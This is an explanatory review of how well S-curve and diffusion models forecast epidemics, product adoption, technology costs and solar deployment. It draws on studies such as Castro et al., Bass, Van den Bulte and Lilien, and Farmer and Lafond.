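In Cook's case, data up to the inflection point were not enough, while in the larger study they gave the ceiling to within 20%. Much of the difference probably comes from the errors. Cook's errors have the same absolute size everywhere, so at the start of his curve, where the true level is 0.007, a typical error is about seven times that level. Errors of 10% of each reading would be far smaller there. His table also gives the full range of results, which is wider than a 90% interval. How much of the curve a forecaster needs therefore depends on how accurate the early readings are. When adoption is low, a survey with a margin of error of a few percentage points is closer to Cook's case.

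Adding readings narrowed the range where Cook's software had succeeded, but did not help where it had failed. He concludes that a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end.

A reader of his post tried a Bayesian fit, which starts from a rough range for each parameter and so always produces an answer. With 10,000 readings from only the left tail, the 90% interval for the growth rate was 0.91 to 1.01, and the true value was 1. The ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point fits the tail equally well. Hourly user counts from a product's first months have much the same limitation.

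In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem call logistic prediction ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data produce large changes in the forecast. They illustrate this with 10,000 simulated outbreaks containing very small errors and with Dutch COVID-19 cases up to 9 April 2020. They conclude that a good fit up to the present does not imply an accurate forecast.

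### Daily counts in an epidemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a real-world test of these ideas, because health ministries published new counts every day and governments urgently wanted to know when cases would peak. Epidemics differ from technology adoption in many ways, but both can grow exponentially at first and slow down later.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted a model to Spain's daily counts up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the country went into lockdown. The model divides people into susceptible, confined, infected and removed, where "removed" covers those who have recovered or died. While few people have been infected, the number of active cases first grows at the rate

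(R₀ − 1) · ρ

where R₀ is the number of people that each infected person infects at the start and ρ is the daily rate at which infected people recover or die. After the lockdown has taken full effect, the rate is

(R₀ · c − 1) · ρ

where c is the share of susceptible people who are still moving about. If R₀ · c is below 1, cases peak and fall. If it is above 1, they continue to grow exponentially, only more slowly.

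The curve bends downward whether a lockdown brings the epidemic to a peak or only slows it, and fitting the model to Spain's data did not establish which would happen there. Only 26% of the parameter values consistent with the data led to a peak. In the other 74%, the epidemic only slowed. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The forecast was conditional on the earlier rules, so the low probability it gave to a peak was not necessarily a mistake.

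To see whether better data would have solved the problem, Castro and colleagues generated an error-free series from the model. With the parameters they chose, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and about every 31 days once it has taken full effect. The lockdown never produces a peak, though the slowdown might well lead an observer to expect one. When they fitted the model to the growing phase only, it still gave a wide range of possible futures, with a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Longer series did not always narrow that range.

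The end was still hard to predict three weeks after the peak, when the possible dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

Other fits came without such warnings. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model and machine learning to forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the actual number was at least ten times as high.

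Daily counts were much better at showing that a turning point had recently passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* analyses the 2003 SARS epidemic in Toronto, which had two waves. It reports that the three turning points would have been detected five, seven and ten days after they occurred. The last one, on 24 May, was the peak of the second wave. With data up to 25 May, the fitted final size of that wave was 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. With data up to 6 June, it was 249, so the first estimate was only 10% too low, although its interval was just too narrow to include the later figure. A weekly count would have taken longer to show the change.

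In at least one case, forecasters correctly named the date in advance. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that put Shanghai's turning point on 13 April, the day it occurred. The forecast succeeded, but it looked only three days ahead, and the bias described above makes it common to forecast a turning point within a few days. To judge the method, we would need to know how often it predicted an imminent turning point when none followed.

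### What outside knowledge can add

Critics of this pessimism accept that the early data are uninformative, but they look for the missing information elsewhere. A forecaster may know the ceiling from other evidence, understand the process that limits growth, or have records of similar cases.

Knowing the ceiling helps a great deal if growth is logistic. The curve can then be written as a straight line:

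ln(y / (L − y)) = k · (t − t₀)

With L fixed, only the slope k and the inflection point t₀ remain, and ordinary regression can estimate both from early data. This worked for the Omicron variant of COVID-19. A variant's share of cases cannot exceed 100%, which fixes L, and Omicron's growth advantage over the earlier Delta variant gave the line a steady slope. A projection shown in Plus, an online mathematics magazine, was made when Omicron accounted for less than 2% of cases, and it agreed with the timing that a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics later recorded.

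For most technologies, 100% of households or firms is only an upper limit on adoption. The last column of this section's first table shows the forecast if the true ceiling is 20% but the forecaster assumes 100%. After six periods, it is nearly double the correct figure. Likewise, an epidemic can infect at most the whole population, but in a simple model an uncontrolled epidemic reaches herd immunity after infecting a share 1 − 1/R₀. That share is a third if R₀ is 1.5 and two thirds if it is 3, and early estimates of R₀ for a new disease are very uncertain.

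Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that logistic forecasts become reliable once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling. They object that a ceiling estimated from the fit may be far too low, making it seem that the curve has passed a third when it hasn't. The rule is potentially useful only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence.

Even knowing the correct ceiling does not completely determine the timing. Starting from 1% with a ceiling of 100%, a logistic curve reaches its inflection point after 6.6 doubling periods, while a curve with the damping term that stays at 1 until halfway takes 5.6. This uncertainty of one doubling period is still far smaller than the uncertainty without a known ceiling, so the ceiling is the most valuable outside information when it is available.

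The second reply is that knowing how the process works can substitute for data. Sandberg and co-authors tested this with five readings taken before the inflection point of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when k was known. This is weaker support than it looks, because the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19 when k was known. If that figure measures the scatter between trials, the typical error of a single estimate did not shrink. Sandberg and co-authors also assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

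Knowledge about the turning point can be more useful. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the Zika epidemic in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. With case counts alone, the estimated final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall to a low level from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the analysis fixed the turning point at the start of February, March or April, the estimates stabilized as more data came in, and they were closer to the full-data result when the assumed date was closer to the real one. A seasonal limit therefore narrows the forecast, though an error in the assumed date also causes an error in the estimated final size.

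Knowing that a physical limit exists helps a forecast less if nobody knows its size, as the oil forecasts show. In small populations, chance also limits how precise a forecast can be. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied theoretical outbreaks that controls were bringing to an end and assumed perfect knowledge of the parameters. The standard deviation of the final outbreak size was larger than its average unless infected people were removed at more than about 2.4 times the rate at which they infected others. Chance events among individuals matter less for a product with millions of buyers, but they could matter for one with a few dozen corporate customers.

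The third reply is to borrow information from similar curves. Marketers do this when they forecast a new product's sales using Bass-model parameters from older products. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) pooled data from many countries to forecast each country's final number of cases. It forecast 1.76 million for the United States, with 99% of those cases by mid-July 2020. Sandberg and colleagues cite the paper as a forecast that was too optimistic despite accounting for the known fitting problems. Pooling can reduce the random errors in each country's fit, but most of these countries were in the first wave of the same pandemic, so their data could not show how large later waves would be.

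Borrowed curves should therefore be complete, and they should resemble the new case in whatever causes growth to slow. A forecaster without such curves can still take into account the direction in which early estimates of the ceiling are usually wrong. Sandberg and co-authors suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping strengthens at least in proportion to the level reached. If damping is strong at the very start and then increases more slowly, they suggest treating the estimate as an upper bound. To choose between the two, a forecaster needs to know something about what limits growth, and the early readings can't show that.

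## Did finer or longer sales data improve forecasts of product adoption?

Longer sales records improved forecasts of adoption, mostly because they extended closer to the sales peak. More frequent data improved estimates of some parameters and forecasts of the next few months' sales, but there is little sign that it improved forecasts of the eventual number of buyers. Most of the evidence comes from marketing research using the Bass model, in which p stands for outside influence, q for imitation and m for the eventual number of buyers.

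### The colour television forecast

In 1966 Frank Bass used yearly figures for 1964 to 1966 to forecast American sales of colour televisions. His model put the peak in 1968, at 6.7 million sets. Manufacturers were more optimistic and built capacity for 14 million colour picture tubes. Sales did peak in 1968, slightly below Bass's forecast, and the downturn hurt the industry badly. Bass describes this in a 2004 commentary, which Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023) quote at length in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*.

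This success did much to make the model popular, but it was one forecast with a two-year horizon. It also had no real error margin, because three yearly figures are just enough to fix three parameters and leave no data for estimating how far sales typically deviate from the curve. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* also reports good predictions of the size and timing of the peak for its eleven products, but those came from fitting historical data. They are better evidence that the curve describes past sales than that it can forecast future ones.

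### How many years are enough?

*The Bass Model*, a guide for practitioners, gives four observations as the minimum for fitting the model by nonlinear regression. With only four, the software can produce an answer, but the answer may not be good.

Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, applied the Bass model to products in several countries. The estimates were unstable when data were limited, and the predicted time to peak sales was consistently too short. A common rule drawn from their work is that accurate forecasts usually need at least six years of data. Srinivasan and Mason (1986) then proposed a better way of fitting the curve, but it still required a long record. Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass himself reviewed both studies in 1990 and concluded that the estimates become stable only when the data include the peak in sales,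 which is too late for forecasting. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* contain the same objection, that a forecaster who already has data on the peak doesn't need the model.

That goes slightly too far. As Krishnan and colleagues reply, managers don't recognise a peak until sales are well past it, so a model that confirms they are near one is still useful. Near the peak, about half of the eventual buyers also have yet to buy. But forecasting how many remain depends on the estimated ceiling, which is the hardest parameter to get right.

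Theory offers some support for a slightly shorter wait. According to *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020), when p is low, forecasters cannot predict the eventual number of adopters until at least two thirds of the way to the sales peak. For a product whose sales peak in year 9, that means year 6 at the earliest, and a forecast made then may still be poor.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares several models' forecasts of home solar adoption on quarters that were left out of the fitting. The Bass model's forecasts of new adopters missed by 47% on average, against 16% for the best model, which represents each household as choosing between buying now and waiting. A simpler model of individual households missed by 22%. The paper attributes the Bass model's poor result to adoption still being at an early stage, before it had formed an S-shape.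 The better models used information about individual households, which total sales counts do not contain, even when they are taken more often.

Krishnan and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of the predicted peak date. They took 18 products, from cordless phones to smartphones, and refitted the Bass model each year from the fifth year to the peak, which gave 130 usable data sets. Doubling the number of years of data was associated with an error in the peak date about 54% smaller. Errors were also about 44% smaller for products launched since 2000 than for older ones, which they attribute to faster word of mouth online.

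The effect of extra years is probably somewhat overstated. Every data set from a given product starts at its launch, so the longer ones also end closer to the peak, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and closeness to the peak. The 130 data sets are also not independent, since they come from only 18 sales histories.

Krishnan and colleagues also offer a check on whether to trust a predicted peak. It divides the growth that the model explains by the random scatter around it:

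VON = ln(S_peak / S_launch) / (√2 · σ)

VON stands for "voice over noise". S_peak and S_launch are the fitted sales at the peak and at launch, and σ is the typical scatter of sales on the logarithmic scale. They recommend a VON of at least 28.7 for an error of about 8% in the peak date, and warn that with a lower VON the error is likely to be around 50%. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, a VON of 28.7 requires yearly sales to stay within about 3% of the fitted curve, which few new products achieve. The check also uses p and q from the same early data as the forecast, so a misleading fit can distort the VON too.

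A column in Communications of the ACM gives a more optimistic view of whether early sales can reveal the whole adoption curve. It fits the Bass model to Tesla's cumulative car sales from 2008 to 2020 and estimates the market size and inflection point, but it does not compare the fit with later sales. It also describes how each new Tesla model took over as sales of the previous one fell. A curve fitted before a new model appears cannot include that model's buyers.

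### Which way short records err

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step to measure how the estimates changed as the sales record grew. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling m rose by about 5%, while the estimate of q fell by about 10% and that of p rose by about 15%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted, a tendency of S-curve fits described in the previous section.

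To test whether this drift came from a growing market or a flaw in the Bass model, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales from a true Bass curve with fixed parameters, added noise and refitted the model. The estimates still drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing, m could come out 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias grew with the noise in the data and the remaining distance to the ceiling, and shrank with more readings.

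Biases of this size affect some forecasts much more than others. The table applies them to a market of 100 buyers with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year.

| | True values | Biased estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in sales | 6.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Sales rate at the peak, per year | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Sales in year 11 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Eventual buyers | 100 | 80 |

The forecast gets the height and date of the peak nearly right, but five years later it is 40% too low, and it leaves out a fifth of the market. A forecaster could therefore predict the peak well, as Bass did with colour television, and still badly underestimate the total market.

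Van den Bulte and Lilien tried a more flexible curve on six innovations, and the added parameters made the drift larger. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can reverse direction, depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed towards early or late buyers. They used a more flexible model that includes the Bass model as a special case, and its forecasts deteriorated faster than the Bass model's as the forecast horizon lengthened. Underestimates of the ceiling are more common in this literature, but because the drift can reverse, an analyst shouldn't simply add 20% to every early estimate.

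### Yearly, quarterly or monthly sales

The length of the sampling interval creates an error of its own. In the Bass model adoption is continuous, while sales figures arrive as totals for a period. The simplest way to fit the model uses the approximation

n(t) = [p + q · N(t − 1)/m] · [m − N(t − 1)]

where n(t) is the number of new adopters in period t and N(t − 1) is the total at the end of the previous period. This holds the number of adopters constant during the period. In reality, someone who buys in January can already influence a friend in June. Researchers call the resulting error data-interval bias.

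At launch, nobody has adopted yet, so the formula for the first period reduces to n = p · m and the analyst reads p directly from the first sales figure. The results below assume true values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year.

| Interval | Share of market adopting in first period | Estimated p, per year | Error in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.58% | 0.0358 | +19% |
| Quarter | 0.78% | 0.0313 | +4.5% |
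| Month | 0.25% | 0.0304 | +1.5% |

The yearly estimate is too high because it treats imitation that happened during the first year as outside influence. Quarterly data remove about three quarters of the error, and monthly data remove most of the small amount that remains.

Results from real products follow the same pattern. Putsis (1996), in *Temporal Aggregation in Diffusion Models of First-Time Purchase*, fitted the model to annual, quarterly and monthly data for five consumer durables. Seasonally adjusted quarterly data gave better parameter estimates than annual data, but monthly data was only marginally better than quarterly. These better estimates don't establish that a forecaster with quarterly data would have predicted the ceiling more accurately.

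In *Yet another look at temporal aggregation in diffusion models of first-time purchase*, Franses, Non and colleagues (2003) showed that combining sales into longer periods raises the estimate of p and, at least in theory, lowers the estimate of q. They supported this with simulations. Their result for q contradicts Putsis's.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much of the curve the data cover. In the example above, the share of non-adopters who buy within a year rises from 3.6% when nobody has the product to 33.6% when almost everybody does, an average slope of 0.30. An analyst who knew the market size and had exact yearly figures for the whole curve would therefore tend to estimate q below its true value of 0.38. The slope at the very beginning is 0.44, so with only early data, the same analyst would tend to estimate q too high.

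Better estimation methods avoid the approximation. Srinivasan and Mason's method uses the exact Bass curve to calculate the share of adopters at the start and end of each period, then multiplies the difference by m. Maximum likelihood, an earlier approach, also gives approximate standard errors for the parameters, and it did better than ordinary regression on eight innovations in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*. Putsis found quarterly data better than annual data with both ordinary and nonlinear regression, which suggests that his gain came partly from having more readings, not only from reducing the data-interval bias.

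### Allowing for Christmas

Sales data for shorter intervals show seasonal swings. Analysts often add monthly sales up into years to remove these swings, which leaves very few data points for estimating three parameters. Peers, Fok and Franses (2012), in *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion*, tried keeping the monthly data and modeling the seasonal pattern instead. They had about 72 months of flat-screen television sales for ten European markets, from February 2004 to around the start of 2010. In Britain, average December sales were 89% above the overall monthly average and April sales were 31% below it. Dutch sales were highest in January, probably because shops cut prices before new models arrived in February.

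Their model treats a seasonal peak as purchases that people have moved from other months. If a shopper waits from October to December, the model adds one sale to December and subtracts one from October, so the seasons don't change total sales. A more obvious approach raises December sales by a fixed percentage without lowering sales in any other month. It forecast the next few months about equally well, but it put the ceiling for the British market at 40 million sets, compared with 50 million in their model, because it didn't count the extra December sales as part of the ceiling.

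To test the forecasts, Peers and his co-authors left out the last three or six months of data and refitted the models. The ordinary Bass model, which ignores the seasons, had larger errors than their flexible seasonal model in all ten markets, by 26% to 140% over three months and 17% to 93% over six. That improvement would help a shop decide how many televisions to order for Christmas.

The gain was much smaller for long-run forecasts. The ordinary model put the peak only a month or two later than the seasonal models did, and its estimates of market size often differed from theirs by 3% to 7%. Nobody could yet check these estimates, since sales were only around their peak when the data ended. Peers and colleagues also state that even the seasonal models forecast too low if the data don't include the peak. Ignoring the seasons did little harm when the data covered a product's whole life, because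 the two sides of the curve were enough to determine its shape.

### The iPhone, by quarter and by year

Few studies separately vary how often sales are recorded and how many years they cover, but Krishnan and colleagues did so for the iPhone. They refitted the Bass model with each added year of data, using quarterly sales in one version and yearly sales in the other. The iPhone went on sale in mid-2007, and they date its actual sales peak to year 9.

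| Data to end of | Years on sale by then | Predicted peak, quarterly data | Predicted peak, yearly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 4.5 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 2013 | about 6.5 | 5.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 2015 | about 8.5 | 6.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 2018 | about 11.5 | 8.5 years | 9.0 years |

Adding seven years of data moved the predicted peak by more than four years, while changing the interval moved it by about half a year at most. Krishnan and colleagues describe the predictions as quite close to the actual peak, but only the last few were. In 2011, both versions implied that sales were already peaking, when the actual peak was about four years away. In every later year, the model also put the peak at about the date of the latest reading or earlier.

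Krishnan and colleagues ran the same comparison for Fitbit activity trackers, and yearly and quarterly data again gave similar answers. Those forecasts are hard to score because the article gives the actual peak as year 7 in one place and year 4 in another. They advise using yearly data, since quarterly sales are noisier, or at least smoothing out seasonal variation first. This doesn't really conflict with the television results, because Krishnan and colleagues fitted a model without seasonality to quarterly sales, whereas Peers and his co-authors showed that modelling seasonality makes the extra readings useful.

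### When the wrong curve fits well

A forecaster also has to decide whether to use the Bass model at all. In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) identified 29 models that earlier work had recommended for forecasting adoption and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. The simulations in the previous section, in which measures of fit were a poor guide to the true curve, come from this paper.

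Meade and Islam therefore looked at stability as well as fit, meaning how much a model's results change as new data come in. They found it easier to identify the right class of models than the best single one. So they combined forecasts from several models, weighted by fit and stability, and the combinations tended to do better than the individual models. Averaging reduces the damage from picking one wrong curve, but it can't help much if all the curves bend too early.

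*An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models* (Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski, 1998) compared eight models on 19 datasets of first purchases of packaged consumer goods. In Krishnan and colleagues' summary, the models used 13 to 26 weeks of data to forecast a 52-week period. The complex models fitted the early weeks better than the simple ones but gave worse forecasts, because the weekly data did not contain enough information to justify the extra parameters.

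The best-known failure of this kind is a forecast of Facebook's decline. In January 2014, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler of Princeton University published *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*. They modelled joining a social network as catching an infection, and leaving it as a recovery that also spreads from person to person. They used weekly Google searches for a network's name as a measure of its use. The model fitted the rise and fall of MySpace, an earlier network, well. Searches for Facebook had begun to fall, and the model predicted that the site would lose 80% of its peak user base between 2015 and 2017.

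Facebook instead grew from 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 to 2.13 billion at the end of 2017. Its data scientists had replied to the paper within days, using similar reasoning to jokingly forecast that Princeton would have no students by 2021.

The forecast failed for at least two reasons, and daily search data would have fixed neither. Searches for a site's name are a poor measure of how many people use it, particularly when users are moving to a phone app that they can open without searching. The model had also been tested on MySpace, a network that collapsed, so its good fit was evidence that it could describe a collapse, not that Facebook was about to have one.

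### Borrowing from earlier products

If a product's own early sales can't determine its future, a forecaster can start from the sales of older products. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) justifies using Bayesian methods, which combine new data with prior expectations, on the grounds that every estimation method is unreliable early in a product's life.

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 applications of diffusion models from 15 articles. They related the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the method of estimation, and combined the results with data from a new case. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, did something similar with a hierarchical model. Its first layer describes how p, q and m vary between products, and its second describes how uncertain the forecaster is about that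 variation. Before launch, the forecast is the average implied by earlier products, and it moves towards the new product's own curve as sales come in. Lenk and Rao contrast this with methods that give reasonable forecasts only after the inflection point.

Borrowing from older products works better when the forecaster knows which ones to learn from. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* draws Bass curves using plausible values of 0.005 and 0.03 for p, and 0.2 and 0.4 for q. By the formula ln(q/p)/(p + q), sales would peak after 6 periods with the two higher values and after 18 with the two lower ones. An average of all past products would therefore be a weak guide to any particular product.

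Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's development and its launch, which is known before the product has any sales. Products with a longer incubation time tended to have a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding incubation time to a Bayesian model significantly improved forecasts early in the product's life.

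*The Bass Model In Action* also describes two forecasts made before launch for real decisions. In 1980 the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders to choose values of p and q for solar batteries. It concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for satisfied users to recommend it, and postponed a large-scale introduction. That forecast can't be scored, because the department acted on it. The satellite television service DirecTV made its forecast in 1992, two years before its launch, using a survey of people's intentions and the history of similar products. The forecast was quite close to actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. This is encouraging for a forecast covering several years, although successful forecasts are more likely than failed ones to end up in teaching materials.

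The same kind of selection affects the older products, because one that failed soon after launch leaves hardly any curve to fit. Collections of past parameters therefore mostly describe successes. The column in Communications of the ACM cites 96% as a common estimate of the failure rate for new ideas. Borrowed values of p and q may be a fair guide to how a successful product will spread, but they don't give the chance that a new product will succeed. Parameters fitted while a product was still growing also carry the biases that Van den Bulte and Lilien found.

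Daily records of earlier products have also been useful. Krishnan and colleagues summarise a 2013 study by Trusov, Rand and Joshi, who used four to eight months of daily data on Facebook apps, along with simulated data, to learn how adoption spreads through a network. Knowing the network's structure from earlier products helped to forecast new ones before launch, provided market conditions were stable.

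The ceiling is harder to borrow than the speed, because it depends on who needs the new product and what they will pay. Forecasters usually estimate it separately, from surveys or the number of potential buyers, but even an apparently safe upper limit can be wrong. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) report in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* that mobile phone penetration had passed 100% in several developed countries, because many people had more than one handset or number. A forecast with a ceiling of one phone per person would have been too low in those countries, even with the correct p and q.

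## Which horizons gave useful forecasts of technology costs and energy deployment?

Simple trend forecasts of technology costs were useful ten or more years ahead, as long as they came with wide error margins. Forecasts of how much solar and wind power the world would build were much worse. Within about ten years, some were several times too low and others two or three times too high.

### A backtest of technology costs

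In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) backtested a simple forecasting rule on 53 technologies. They started with 66 series of yearly costs or prices, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant decline. Most of these are chemicals, but the others include transistors, solar panels, beer and milk. Many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years.

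The rule treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift, the model of lasting shocks described earlier. A forecast τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and continues at the average yearly change over a window of T years:

forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ, where μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t − T)) / T

For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond used a rolling window of five yearly changes, which takes six readings. From each window they forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward by a year, making 6,391 forecasts in all. They chose a short window to get as many forecasts as possible, not because they expected it to be the most accurate.

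### Two sources of error

A forecast made this way can miss because the drift estimate is wrong or because new shocks arrive:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + sum of the next τ yearly shocks

If yearly shocks are independent, the earlier formulas for a random walk with volatility σ give the next τ shocks a total variance of σ²τ and the drift estimate a variance of σ²/T. The forecast applies that estimate for τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

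variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/T)

The table gives the standard error in multiples of σ.

| Forecast horizon | 5-year window | 20-year window | 40-year window | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The two terms are equal when the window is as long as the horizon. With a shorter window, most of the variance comes from the drift estimate, so more data help a lot. Once the window is longer than the horizon, most of the variance comes from future shocks, which more data cannot reduce. For a ten-year forecast, lengthening the window from 5 to 20 years cuts the error from 5.5σ to 3.9σ, but adding another 20 years cuts it only to 3.5σ. The length of the window makes little difference to a one-year forecast.

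In the backtest, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation. In their corrected model, a share θ of each year's new shock carries over into the following year, so the shocks cancel out less. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a simple approximation for long windows and horizons:

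variance of the error ≈ σ² · (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) · (τ + τ²/T)

Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matched the forecast errors well at horizons from 1 to 20 years. This value multiplies the variance by about 1.9 and the standard error by about 1.4. Under their full formula, the ten-year errors for windows of 5, 20 and 40 years become 7.1σ, 5.2σ and 4.8σ.

They chose this θ to fit the errors, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore also compensate for something missing from the model, such as drift that changes over time. The correction is still useful because a single value of θ works at twenty horizons.

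In practice, too, errors fell steadily as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for longer windows, so the backtest is weak evidence on whether a 40-year window would beat a 20-year one.

The error margins may be too narrow for a technology whose future is in doubt. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 series they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few series were long enough to test this.

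### Predicting a price and predicting its direction

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels. Over the 33 years to 2013, the price of panels fell by about 10% a year, with a volatility of 0.15, to $0.82 per watt of capacity. The table shows the full formula's results using these rounded figures.

| Years after 2013 | Median forecast, per watt | 95% range | Chance of a price above 2013's |
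|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The level of solar prices gets harder to predict as the horizon lengthens, but the direction gets easier. Over one year, the price should stay within about a third of the median forecast, which is accurate enough for a budget, but there is a one in four chance that it will rise. Over 17 years, a rise is unlikely, but the top of the forecast range is more than 50 times the bottom. The 17-year forecast could help a government decide whether to support solar power, but its range is too wide for a company signing a fixed-price contract for 2030.

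Forecasts are also less precise for technologies that improve quickly. Across the 53 technologies, volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Milk costs fell by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, so a ten-year forecast from a 20-year window has a standard error of about 11%. DRAM, a type of computer memory, had a volatility of 0.38, which gives the same kind of forecast a standard error of a factor of 7.

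### Does knowing future production help?

Time may be only a proxy for what makes costs fall. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimated this percentage at 23% for solar modules. They tested Wright's law against the simple time trend on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, again using five-year windows and horizons of up to 20 years.

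In the test, the experience curve used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, but it was only slightly more accurate than the time trend. This is because cumulative production in most of these industries grew at a fairly steady exponential rate, so knowing production added little to knowing the date. If production growth is exactly constant, the two rules have the same error formula.

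This second test supports the general approach, but it reuses nearly all the data from the first, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also leaves the size of the autocorrelation correction unsettled. Lafond and colleagues used θ = 0.19, the average from the individual series, which raises the standard error by about 17%, compared with 38% for θ = 0.63.

The two rules give different cost forecasts when production departs from its trend, for example because a government pays for a rapid expansion. If production drives costs down, forecasting costs also requires forecasting deployment.

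### The IEA's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes long-term energy projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted its solar projections against the capacity that countries later installed. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), the chart used 13 editions from a 16-year period. Hoekstra said that every projection since 2002 had assumed the solar sector would hardly grow or would even shrink. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised the starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant yearly additions from there.

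In early 2016, the IEA projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling out and starting to decline in 2017, according to a Business Insider article republished by Pulse Ghana. The world had added about the same amount in 2015, when capacity rose by 51 GW according to figures in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017). The IEA's 2018 outlook had a higher starting point, but its main scenario showed additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

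The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) reports additions of 514 GW in 2025. That is ten times the level projected in early 2016 and nearly six times the level the 2018 edition projected for 2035.

How bad such a projection looks depends on the horizon and on what it measures. Additions grew by an average of about 26% a year between 2015 and 2025. If they had grown at exactly that rate, a forecast of constant additions made at the end of 2015 would have had these errors:

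| Years ahead | Error in yearly additions | Error in total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −21% | −5% |
| 5 | −69% | −37% |
| 10 | −90% | −70% |

Total capacity one year ahead was easy to predict, because most of it already existed. A poor forecasting method can therefore look accurate at that horizon. Its errors show up much sooner in forecasts of yearly additions, which also matter more to a factory owner planning how many panels to make.

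These IEA scenarios were poor forecasts, though a common defence is that they were policy scenarios and not meant as forecasts. The chart that Koomey discusses uses the New Policies Scenario, and *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) notes that typical baseline models assume unchanged policies. If governments later adopt stronger policies, faster growth doesn't show that the scenario was wrong on its own terms. But after several misses in the same direction, a reader could have expected another.

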